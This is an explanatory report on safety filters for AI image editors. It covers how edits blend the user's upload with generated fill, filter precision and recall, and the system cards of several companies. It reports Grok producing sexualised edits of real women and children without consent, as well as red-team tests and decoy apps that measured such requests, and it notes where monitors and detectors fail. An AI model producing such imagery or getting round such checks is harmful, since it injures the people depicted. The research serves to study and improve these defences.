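# Safety filtering for AI image editing when the user supplies the sensitive context

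## What makes checking an edited image different from checking a new one?

AI image editors change a user's uploaded picture on request, for example by removing a passer-by, swapping the background, widening the frame or putting a different coat on someone. The companies behind these editors also run safety filters, programs that block requests or results that break company rules on, for example, nudity, violence or hatred. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* that research on filters for image tools has mainly dealt with simpler tools that generate a picture from a written description alone.

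When a model generates a new image, it produces everything in the image, including any nudity. An edited image also contains material from the user's original, so any nudity may have been there before the edit. A filter that checks only the finished image cannot distinguish nudity the model added from nudity that was already there.

### How generators and editors work

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to pictures and teaching a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's written prompt, until a clean picture remains. Some newer systems use another method. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator the company built into GPT-4o that year as autoregressive, which means that it produces an image piece by piece,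 with each piece depending on the earlier ones. The difference matters little for filtering, because both methods turn a prompt into a picture.

Editing starts from an existing picture. In inpainting, the user marks a region and the model replaces it with generated content. The marked region becomes a mask, a map of the pixels the edit may change. Outpainting extends a picture beyond its borders, so the mask covers a blank margin around the photo. Google Cloud's *Edit images overview* lists four types of mask-based editing: inserting objects, removing them, replacing a background and expanding the frame.

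In an instruction edit, the user types a request such as "make the red car blue", and the model finds the car without needing a mask. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts InstructPix2Pix among the first systems of this kind. Its developers further trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on synthetic examples of edits. Later developers added human-annotated examples, and then language models that understand the request better.

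Three terms help from here on. The fill is the content the AI adds. The supplied context is everything in the uploaded picture that the edit keeps or builds on. The composite is the finished picture, with both in it. For an edit with a mask, a short formula connects them:

result = (1 − M) × original + M × fill

The formula applies to each pixel separately. "Original" is the pixel's colour value in the uploaded picture, "fill" is the value the AI generated at the same spot, and M is the mask's value there. The pixel keeps its original value where M is 0 and takes the fill value where M is 1, because the other term becomes zero. Many editors soften the mask's edge to hide the seam, so M takes fractional values along the border. *MaskFlow* (Xu, Yong and colleagues, 2026) does this by blurring the mask. If the original pixel has a brightness of 200, the fill 100, and M is 0.25, the result is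 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 175.

An editor can apply the formula once at the end or repeatedly during the edit. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) describes a method that applies it after every denoising step, using a noised copy of the upload in place of the original. *ReFlex* (2025) applies the same formula only during the early steps, and to latents, the compressed numerical form in which many models handle pictures.

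The model generates the fill to fit the pixels around it. Fitting means making sense as part of the picture as well as matching its texture. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) adapted an ordinary diffusion model to inpainting without retraining it. In an early attempt on a picture of a dog, a single pass filled the hole with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of the animal. The method therefore adds some noise back and denoises again, several times at each stage, which lets the new region adjust to the old one. The benefit levelled off at about ten repeats.

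A filter therefore cannot tell from the prompt alone what the fill will show. The same prompt can produce different fills in a hospital ward scene and a beach scene, because the image the user supplies also shapes the fill.

### Editors that redraw the whole picture

The formula describes an edit that leaves every pixel outside the mask exactly as the user uploaded it, but many current editors do not preserve those pixels exactly.

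In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finishing an inpainting job, using about 272,000 altered pictures they made from 3,124 photographs. The software can paste the fill back into the original photo, as Adobe Firefly did when they used it through Photoshop in early 2024, or it can return the whole picture as the model regenerated it. The regenerated picture looks the same at a glance, but the pixels outside the mask have changed slightly. In one example, a skier's teeth, sunglasses and beard differ a little from the photo, although the requested edit didn't involve his face.

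The researchers then ran existing forensic detectors, which try to find the altered region without seeing the original. They scored each detector from 0 to 1, where 1 means it marked exactly the right pixels. CAT-Net, the best detector on pasted edits, averaged 0.89 on those and 0.02 on regenerated pictures. Further training on regenerated pictures helped a good deal (another detector, MMFusion, rose from 0.13 to 0.74), but detectors trained on one editing model's output did badly on the output of others.

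Instruction editors alter even more of the picture, since many have no mask to limit the edit. He et al. explain that the models they study use the uploaded picture as a fixed reference and build the whole new picture from noise at once. Nothing in the design marks some parts as finished, so the model has to redraw even the areas that should stay the same, and it makes small mistakes. When they asked Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor from Alibaba, to add something to a portrait, it also changed the portrait's tone. When they asked it to remove something from another scene, it moved an elephant. *SR-Edit* (2026) lists loss of a person's identity among the side effects of edits that otherwise succeed.

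Even when a user draws a mask, the edit may not stay inside it. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers says that its current models treat the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. Developers reported a similar problem with an earlier model, gpt-image-1, in the forum thread *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*. OpenAI's support staff replied that this was a known limitation and confirmed that masks still worked as expected in the older DALL·E 2.

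Unlike a forensic investigator, a company that runs an editor has the original upload and can subtract it from the edited image. If the edit was pasted into the original, the subtraction isolates the changed region. If the AI redrew the whole image, it generated every pixel, and many differ slightly from the original, so software has to estimate which differences are part of the edit. *SR-Edit* makes such estimates to improve picture quality, and a safety filter could use the same approach, but its estimate of what the AI added would have errors.

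### What a filter has to work with

A filter for new images has two things to examine, the prompt and the output. An edit offers more.

| Material | New image from text | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded picture or pictures | No | Yes |
| Mask | No | Sometimes |
| Finished picture | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between upload and finished picture | No | Yes |

An edited image can be compared with the uploaded original, which a new image doesn't have. A before-and-after check makes this comparison and judges the change. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, an automated judge receives the original, the edited picture and the instruction for each edit, and uses the original to work out what is new. An input check examines the uploaded picture, the prompt or both before the editor makes anything, and an output check examines the finished picture before the user sees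 it. Companies can combine these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists checks on the request, on uploaded pictures, on the two together and on the result.

The table simplifies what happens in practice. OpenAI's tools accept several uploaded pictures at once, so one edit can draw on more than one photo. According to OpenAI's developer reference, users can also guide an edit by drawing on a transparent layer over the picture instead of using a mask, so part of the request arrives as a drawing. In a conversation, the model by default chooses whether to make a new picture or edit an existing one, so the "original" in a third round of changes may be an image the AI produced in the second.

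### Two kinds of sensitive context

Yang and colleagues treat the safety of an uploaded picture and the intent of the edit as separate questions. A user can upload a violent photo and ask the editor to improve its quality or to cover the violent part. The first request doesn't mention violence, and both requests use the same photo, so a filter has to check the photo and the instruction together.

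Some supplied context, such as nudity, open wounds and hate symbols, is sensitive in itself, and a filter can look for it without knowing anything else about the request. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues sorts such content into 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam. Deception is harder to detect from the image alone than a wound is, because it usually depends on what someone says the picture shows.

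The supplied context can also be an ordinary photo that becomes sensitive because it shows a real person. A nudity or violence classifier would find nothing to flag in a photo of a clothed woman standing in a kitchen. But the photo can be used for nudification, the use of AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised one. This abuse is well documented and falls mostly on women. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) describes how it differs from the older face-swap deepfake, in which the abuser moved someone's face into an existing pornographic picture, so explicit material was present from the start. In nudification by inpainting, the abuser keeps the face and the surroundings and has the AI regenerate the body. The researchers judge such a picture by whether it is sexualised, whether it is convincing as a photograph and whether people could recognise the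 person in it. The AI generates the nudity, while the recognisable face comes from the uploaded photo. The result is nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent.

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI treated uploaded images of people as a separate risk. It warned that without safeguards, the new tool could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. At launch, OpenAI did not allow any edits to realistic photos of children.

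A picture can be sensitive in both ways. A nude portrait shows nudity and a person who may not have agreed to the edit. Real places raise a related problem, since viewers who recognise a street may assume the rest of the picture shows what really happened there. OpenAI's 2026 system card lists convincing fakes of real people, places or events as a risk that grows with realism.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

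Many filters rely on classifiers, which give a picture or text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category they cover. A higher score means a violation is more likely. The company picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

Suppose 1,000 people send edits to a service, and 50 of those edits break its rules. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 60 edits, of which 40 are violations. Its recall, the share of violations that it catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged edits that are violations, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The other 20 flagged edits are over-refusals, which the filter blocked although the service's rules allow them.

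If the company lowers the threshold to 0.3, the filter flags 140 edits and catches 48 of the 50 violations. Recall rises to 96%, but precision falls to 34%, and 92 people with permissible requests get an error message.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 5 edits in 1,000 break the rules, a filter with the same error rates as before at the 0.5 threshold will catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others, so its precision drops to 16%. A filter's precision can therefore be much higher on a test set full of violations than in daily use.

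A score of 0.5 also has no fixed meaning. Yang and colleagues scored a collection of labelled pictures with OpenAI's moderation classifier and, in each category, kept the unsafe pictures with the highest scores. Those 330 pictures still averaged only 0.33, against 0.0009 for the safe ones. An average that low means at least a third of the unsafe pictures scored below 0.5. The classifier separated the two groups well, but a company that used 0.5 as its cutoff would have let many plainly unsafe pictures through.

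OpenAI published figures for one such choice in the 2025 addendum. To enforce its ban on editing photos of children, it built a classifier that labels uploads as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child, and set it to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 of realistic children, recall for realistic children was 97% and precision 80%. The classifier therefore missed roughly 33 children and wrongly labelled roughly 270 other pictures as children. OpenAI acknowledges that many of these wrong labels fall on young-looking adults.

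Adding another check can have much the same effect as lowering a threshold. In tests built from outside testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards, OpenAI let its chat model refuse requests in addition to the other filters. This raised the rate of avoiding unsafe output from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the rate of avoiding over-refusal from 94.1% to 85.6%. On text prompts meant to reflect everyday use, the extra refusals barely changed either rate.

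### Five requests

The difficulties are easier to see in particular edits.

1. A parent wants to remove a stranger from a family beach photo. The upload shows real people in swimwear, perhaps children among them. The fill is sand and water.

2. Someone uploads a photo of a clothed colleague and asks the editor to undress her. The photo would suit a staff directory. All the nudity is in the fill, and her face is in the supplied context.

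3. A newspaper's picture editor wants to blur the wounded in a war photograph. The upload is graphic, and the edit hides part of what it shows. The composite is still recognisably a picture of people hurt in a war.

4. A photographer wants to extend the backdrop of a nude portrait for which an adult model posed willingly. This is outpainting, and the fill is a strip of plain studio wall. The composite contains exactly as much nudity as the upload did.

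5. A user adds a fire to a photo of a real building. The building is unremarkable and so, in most pictures, are flames. Together they look like a news photograph of something that never happened.

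## What do people ask image editors to do with photos of others?

Of the five requests above, undressing a colleague is the kind researchers have counted most. They can't see what people type into a private editor, so their evidence comes from a social network where requests are public, websites that advertise nudification, a web forum, and decoy editors that one group built to record requests.

### Grok on X

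Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network, X. A user can reply to someone's post, ask Grok to change the photo in it and receive the new picture as another public post. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted a fake sexual picture used to need a tool, a photo, a private place to make the picture and somewhere else to publish it, but on X only had to post one reply.

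xAI launched the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, compared the nine days before his post with the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The account's output rose from 311,762 images to more than 4.4 million. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photos or to put them in bikinis.

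Researchers then estimated how much of this output was sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives an estimate for AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that audits online platforms. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate, based its estimate on a random sample. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a day of posts, and her figures appear in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026).

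| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexual images of women | 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
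| Oh | 24 hours of posts in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

The Times extrapolated from its share to an estimate of 1.8 million images of women. The CCDH estimated about three million images of women, men and children. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated more than 23,000 in total. Part of the gap between the Times and CCDH estimates is because the Times counted only women. Bouchaud, the Times and the CCDH all used AI models to sort the pictures, and people checked some of the results.

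These are counts of finished pictures. The CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Under the CCDH's definition, a beach photo that its owner asked Grok to brighten counts the same as a photo in which Grok replaced a woman's clothes with a bikini. So we can't tell from the percentages how much of the bare skin Grok added and how much was already in the supplied photos. But words for women, for clothing and for removing things were among the most common in Bouchaud's collection of image prompts, which leaves little doubt that the requests generally leaned toward removing women's clothing.

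Bouchaud also found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. These figures cover every kind of mention, including ordinary questions, so they don't show what share of edits used another person's photo. Some edits were degrading in ways a nudity count doesn't measure. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* lists one that put Nazi symbols on a Holocaust survivor and others that suggested physical assault.

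### The January restrictions and the tests that followed

On 9 January, with several governments already investigating, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. In theory, card details make an abuser easier to trace. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert whom Nolan interviewed, objected that false details are easy to supply and that tracing someone afterwards does not limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The Times reported that the number of images still fell considerably.

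On 14 January, X went further and announced measures against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", which applied to paying users too (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also blocked all users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The first rule could refer to editing photos that already show a bikini or to edits that add one. Press reports took it to mean edits that add one.

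Conger and colleagues found that, after the change, the Grok account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in some other close-fitting clothes. The rule also did not cover Grok's own app and website.

Nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed or was vulnerable. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and Grok did not produce any. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time.

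The reporters wrote the 98 requests by hand, so the results don't measure how often real users ask for such things. The fall from 82% to 67% may be chance, since xAI wouldn't say whether it had changed anything in between. But the reporters often stated the lack of consent in the request, so a check on the text alone could have caught those requests.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) covers Guardian tests in October, in which several companies' chatbots removed hijabs from made-up portraits of women but refused some requests to remove a dress.

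### What users still got from Grok after the rule

The most careful study of requests on X covers the period after both restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok made images in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

The researchers gave an AI model each conversation and its available pictures to determine whether the user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and whether Grok had complied. To judge compliance, the model compared the original picture with the result. It flagged 2,643 conversations. A human annotator reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations studied. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the photo. Excluding these lowers the figure to 2.94%.

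The annotator rejected 42% of the flags, although the model had the text and usually both pictures. Some of these cases were hard for people too. When three researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether the person was real, whether the two pictures showed the same person and whether the result was intimate.

The share could also be somewhat higher than 3%. The 200 conversations included only 100 of the roughly 47,000 that the model had not flagged. If 1% of those 47,000 were missed cases, the total would be about 2,000 and the share 4%. The true share may be higher still, because X could have removed some of the deleted pictures for breaking its rules.

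This 3% is not comparable with the CCDH's 65%, because the CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate imagery that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues also have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so their figure does not show how much abuse changed. Their sample leaves out every request that Grok refused without making an image, so it measures how often image-making ended in abuse and gives little indication of how often people tried.

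Most of the confirmed requests concerned clothing. About 60% asked for more exposed skin, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for the removal of clothes or more nudity. Many requests fell into several of these groups. Another 20% changed the person's pose or the camera angle. Some requests used a second uploaded picture to show what the user wanted, so the prompt revealed little about the intended edit.

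The 1,526 cases of abuse came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. An account's history is therefore useful evidence for a company to consider alongside the individual edit.

### Editors without filters

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, also hosts Spaces, small web apps that let people try a model in a browser. Its policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a July report from AI Forensics, examined whether anything enforces that policy inside the apps.

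The researchers first gave each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces the same request to undress a person in an AI-generated photo. Seven did it. One request per model is a small test, but they didn't disguise what they wanted.

For the second part, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. The model found code that checks the output in only 3% of them, and found none that checks the prompt or the uploaded picture. The audit covered only the Spaces' own code, so it would have missed a filter at an outside service that a Space calls. The language model may also have misread some of the code.

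The researchers also published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they logged 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

In this experiment, 73% of all submissions (about 790) were sexual. Of these, 83% (about 655, or 61% of all submissions) were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people in that group were women. Minors were the target of 6.7% of the sexual requests (about 53, or 5% of all submissions). The remaining 27% of submissions were everyday jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

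The researchers couldn't tell how many of the uploaded photos showed real people, because some may have been AI-generated. They also counted requests rather than users and deliberately stored nothing that could identify a user, so someone who got the error message and reworded the request would count twice.

An August update to AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The group ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces and found apps that could, which suggests that a host could screen for them without reading every line of code.

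### Why 73% is not the rate of abuse on an ordinary editor

Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound for apps of this kind, because they had not advertised the decoys as sexual. That's reasonable for unfiltered Spaces, but the bound doesn't apply to a mainstream editor, because filters affect which editors people use.

Suppose a million people use a large editor, and 5,000 of them want a sexual picture of someone they know. The editor refuses, and all 5,000 move to an unfiltered site where 2,000 other people are restoring family photos. Abusers then make up 71% of the unfiltered site's users, though they were 0.5% of the large editor's. Requests on the unfiltered site therefore overstate how common this demand is, while requests on the large editor understate it because people who expect a refusal stop asking.

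Even a mainstream service can produce sexualised pictures at a high rate. In January, weak safeguards and a public craze were enough to make them a large part of Grok's output on X.

Data on ordinary editing are scarce. The nearest figure is the other 97% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues examined, but it is only a rough guide because it includes pictures that Grok made from text alone and comes from a service that had restricted image-making to subscribers. The study also doesn't break the harmless requests down by type.

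The share of requests that are abusive strongly affects how many of a filter's flags are correct. The filter from the earlier example catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags about 2% of permissible edits. If 61% of requests are abusive, as on the decoys, about 98% of its flags will be correct. If only 3% are abusive, about 54% will be. A company that tuned its filter on traffic from an unfiltered site would therefore badly underestimate how many ordinary users it would block.

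### From celebrities to anyone with a photo

Older methods needed many pictures of the same person, which made famous people easier targets. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied downloadable models that people had adapted to generate images of one particular individual. Up to December 2024, one large repository held 34,439 models tagged as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads. The researchers examined about 2,000 such models from two repositories more closely and found that 96% targeted women.

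Such a model could be made from about 20 photos, which are easier to gather for an actress than for a neighbour. The researchers studied names, tags and descriptions and generated no pictures, so they can't say what people did with the downloads. They also searched for the celebrity tag, which made them likely to find famous targets, but one supposed celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

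These models have been hard to remove. When the repository banned models of real people in 2025, users organised to save the deleted files and upload them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported.

Nudification sites need only one photo of a clothed person, which the user uploads and the site edits to make the person appear nude. In July 2024, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular sites for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024). Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Ten mentioned that the user needed the subject's consent, three of them only in their terms of service. Seven required the subject to be an adult, again only in the terms. The researchers refused to upload anyone's picture, so their findings cover what the sites advertised, not how well the editing worked.

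A more recent study suggests that targets are now less often celebrities. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 80,366 posts from a section of 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users ask others to make sexual pictures of people whose photos they post. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. People who were not celebrities accounted for 55.8% of the targets, against 4.7% in earlier research. Requests for images of them outnumbered requests for images of celebrities by nearly three to one.

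Part of that jump comes from the change of venue. The earlier research covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, while this forum had no such limit. The AI system that separated celebrities from private people was right for 88 of 100 test images, and it would have counted any minor celebrity it failed to recognise as a private person. The researchers also treated all 8,203 videos as abusive after checking 200. The main finding still seems to hold, because other studies point the same way. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the requests to the AI Forensics decoys. On X, Fontana and colleagues classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, though their model got a target's public role right only about half the time.

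The 4chan study also shows that AI-image detectors can miss edited photographs. Of the 15,902 still images, 2,363 were real photographs in which AI had changed only the clothed area. A commercial detector had labelled them as real because most of each picture was unaltered, so the researchers had to train a separate detector to find them.

### Harm to the people in the photos

Much of the research on harm covers image-based sexual abuse in general, including the sharing of real intimate photos. Fontana and colleagues cite McGlynn and colleagues (2021), who interviewed 75 people and found that the damage went beyond immediate distress to broken relationships, isolation and a feeling that one's whole existence was under threat. Gibson and colleagues add that people who make synthetic pictures may also use them to extort or harass the person shown. In the University of Florida's *Tracing the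 online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026), Kevin Butler, a co-author of the Gibson study, sees "a strong link" between NCII and domestic violence.

Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of sexual deepfakes.

Platforms can be slow to take pictures down. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on X on 15 January 2026. In an earlier audit by Qiwei and colleagues, described by Fontana and colleagues, X promptly removed intimate images reported as copyright violations but removed none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity over three weeks.

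## What checks do today's image editors run, and when?

A takedown like the ones X handled so slowly comes after the harm has begun. The company that runs the editor can act sooner by refusing the request, rejecting the uploaded photo or withholding the finished picture. It has to automate nearly all of these checks because people make so many images. Users of OpenAI's image products, for example, make more than 3 billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

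OpenAI describes its checks in system cards, the safety reports it publishes alongside new models. Its cards from March 2025, April 2026 and September 2026 show how the checks work and how they have changed.

### One edit, from request to result

In the design OpenAI described in September 2026, a newspaper picture editor's request to blur the wounded in a war photograph passes through several checks.

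Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and refuses any request that violates them. This check should refuse an explicit request to undress a colleague, because the text alone shows the violation, and should allow a request to blur injured people. OpenAI doesn't state whether the language model sees the uploaded photo at this stage or only the text.

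The request then reaches the image system, where a second model, the monitor, checks all the text and every uploaded picture. The monitor was trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies and the intent behind a prompt. If it finds that any input breaks the policies, the system makes no image. The system could therefore reject the war photo at this point, even though the newspaper wants to show less of the injuries.

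OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits. It includes this analysis in the card's summary of safeguards but gives it no entry in the detailed description, so the monitor probably does this job too. Checking the picture and prompt together is useful when neither is alarming alone, as with an ordinary portrait and a vaguely worded request. It could also help the newspaper, by showing that the edit makes a violent picture milder. But OpenAI mentions only malicious edits, and doesn't say whether a good purpose can stop the monitor from blocking an upload.

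If the edit goes ahead, the monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's card does not mention comparing the result with the upload. A monitor that looked only at the blurred photograph could still block it as violent.

Some safeguards run alongside this sequence. In 2025, OpenAI used software from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn to compare every upload with known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejected and reported confirmed matches and banned the accounts. This check doesn't need to assess the requested edit, because the uploaded picture is illegal whatever the user wants done to it. OpenAI also looks for misuse after it has happened. For biological risks, such as diagrams that could help someone make a toxin, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

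### How OpenAI's design has changed

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, describes a stage between the 2025 design and the present one.

| Stage | March 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the image system receives the request | The chat model can refuse | Safety classifiers | Policy check by a language model |
| Text and uploaded pictures | Text and image classifiers | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor, now also trained on prompt intent |
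| Picture and prompt together | Not described | Not described | Combined analysis for malicious edits |
| Finished picture | Reasoning monitor and classifiers for child abuse material | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |

In 2025 the reasoning monitor examined only finished pictures, and classifiers checked what the user sent. By April 2026 the monitor examined both. A classifier that scores photos for nudity, for example, gives a photo much the same score whatever the user plans to do with it. A model that can read a policy, a request and a picture can take the plan into account. The April monitor had access to both the text and the pictures, so it may already have considered them together, but OpenAI first listed considering them together as a safeguard in September.

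In both 2026 cards, OpenAI also reports moving from evaluating the checks by "raw taxonomy-matching" (whether content fits a listed category) to evaluating them by whether an output is likely to do real harm. This could matter a good deal for edits such as the photographer's widened nude portrait, which fits the nudity category even though the added strip of studio wall is harmless. But OpenAI gives no examples of edits that the new approach treats differently, and no measurement of what the combined analysis adds.

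### What Google, Midjourney and xAI disclose

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a similar sequence for an image model that Google offers to developers. Safety filters assess the prompt, any uploaded picture and the generated images. If they flag the prompt or the upload, the edit stops with an error. If they flag some of the generated images, the developer receives only the others, perhaps two of the four requested.

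According to Google's list of filter codes, filters for hate, violence, sexual content, children and celebrities apply to both the prompt and the finished image. Filters for insults, vulgar language and personal information such as home addresses apply only to the prompt, while a filter for people and faces applies only to the output. The list has no separate codes for uploaded pictures, although Google states that it checks them. The sample error messages for a blocked input all cite "sensitive words" in the prompt, so a developer whose photo triggered the filter could mistakenly look for the problem in the prompt.

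Imagen can also score an image for a topic without blocking it. In Google's example, the system calculates a health score but doesn't filter on it. This is sensible for an editor, since otherwise a clinic cropping a photo of a rash might get an error just because the picture is medical.

Google Cloud says its Gemini image models can refuse a request themselves, and that filters then check the prompt and the response. It doesn't specify in that description whether "prompt" includes an uploaded photo. The policy behind these checks expressly forbids helping to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

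Google publishes much more about how well its image models edit than about how safely they do it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), a model card from June, reports scores on ten editing tests, including character editing, text changes and edits that combine several people. The scores come from people's side-by-side comparisons, and the tables also rank editors from OpenAI, xAI and others. The safety section names the types of testing Google did and lists "safety filtering" among the safeguards, but it gives no results and refers readers to the underlying language model's card for more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February card for the model nicknamed Nano Banana 2, follows the same pattern.

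In 2024, Midjourney began testing an editor for pictures from users' own computers. Midjourney's *External Image Editor* announced a new AI moderator that examines the prompt, the uploaded images, the mask and the output together. The mask is useful because it shows where the user wants the change, which a short prompt may not. A mask over someone's clothes suggests a different purpose from a mask over the sky behind them. OpenAI's September card does not mention masks.

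Midjourney hoped that the new moderator would reduce false positives and give users more freedom. A check that assesses the whole request can let more harmless edits through, although most companies present additional checks as a way to catch more abuse. Midjourney gave no figures, and it limited the first release to established customers, such as people with yearly memberships or at least 10,000 images. This gave its human moderators time to adjust and limited early access to users who risked losing an established account if they abused the editor.

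xAI has disclosed less about how its checks work. Its January statement, which Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes, attributes the new restriction on X to "technological measures". The phrase could cover a check on the words, the photo, the result or all of them. Whatever they were, some safeguards were having an effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. At the same time, people who went to Grok's own website or app could still make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity.

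A safeguard on one product may not protect people from another product of the same company. A company can also withdraw a feature from one product while keeping it in others. In July 2026 Google added Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth, so that users could generate imaginary scenes based on real places. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google began removing the feature a day later, after people shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. Google noted that people trust Google Earth to show the world reliably. The same fake landscape is more likely to deceive someone there than in an app that people open to make pictures.

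Google went further with Gemini Omni Flash, a video-editing model that can change what a person in a video says. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) explains that the company is restricting this ability until it better understands how to offer it safely. Withholding a whole type of edit avoids having to judge each request, but it also denies that edit to honest users.

### How much a second check adds

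For its April 2026 card, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and collected 3,112 images from ChatGPT Images 2.0. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke the rules. The prompt check would have stopped 529 of those 685 (77.2%), and the check on finished images would have stopped 598 (87.3%). Together they would have stopped 658 (96.1%).

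The totals are enough to work out how the two checks overlapped:

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image check alone would have let 87 violating pictures through. The prompt check caught 60 of those, leaving 27, or 3.9% of the 685.

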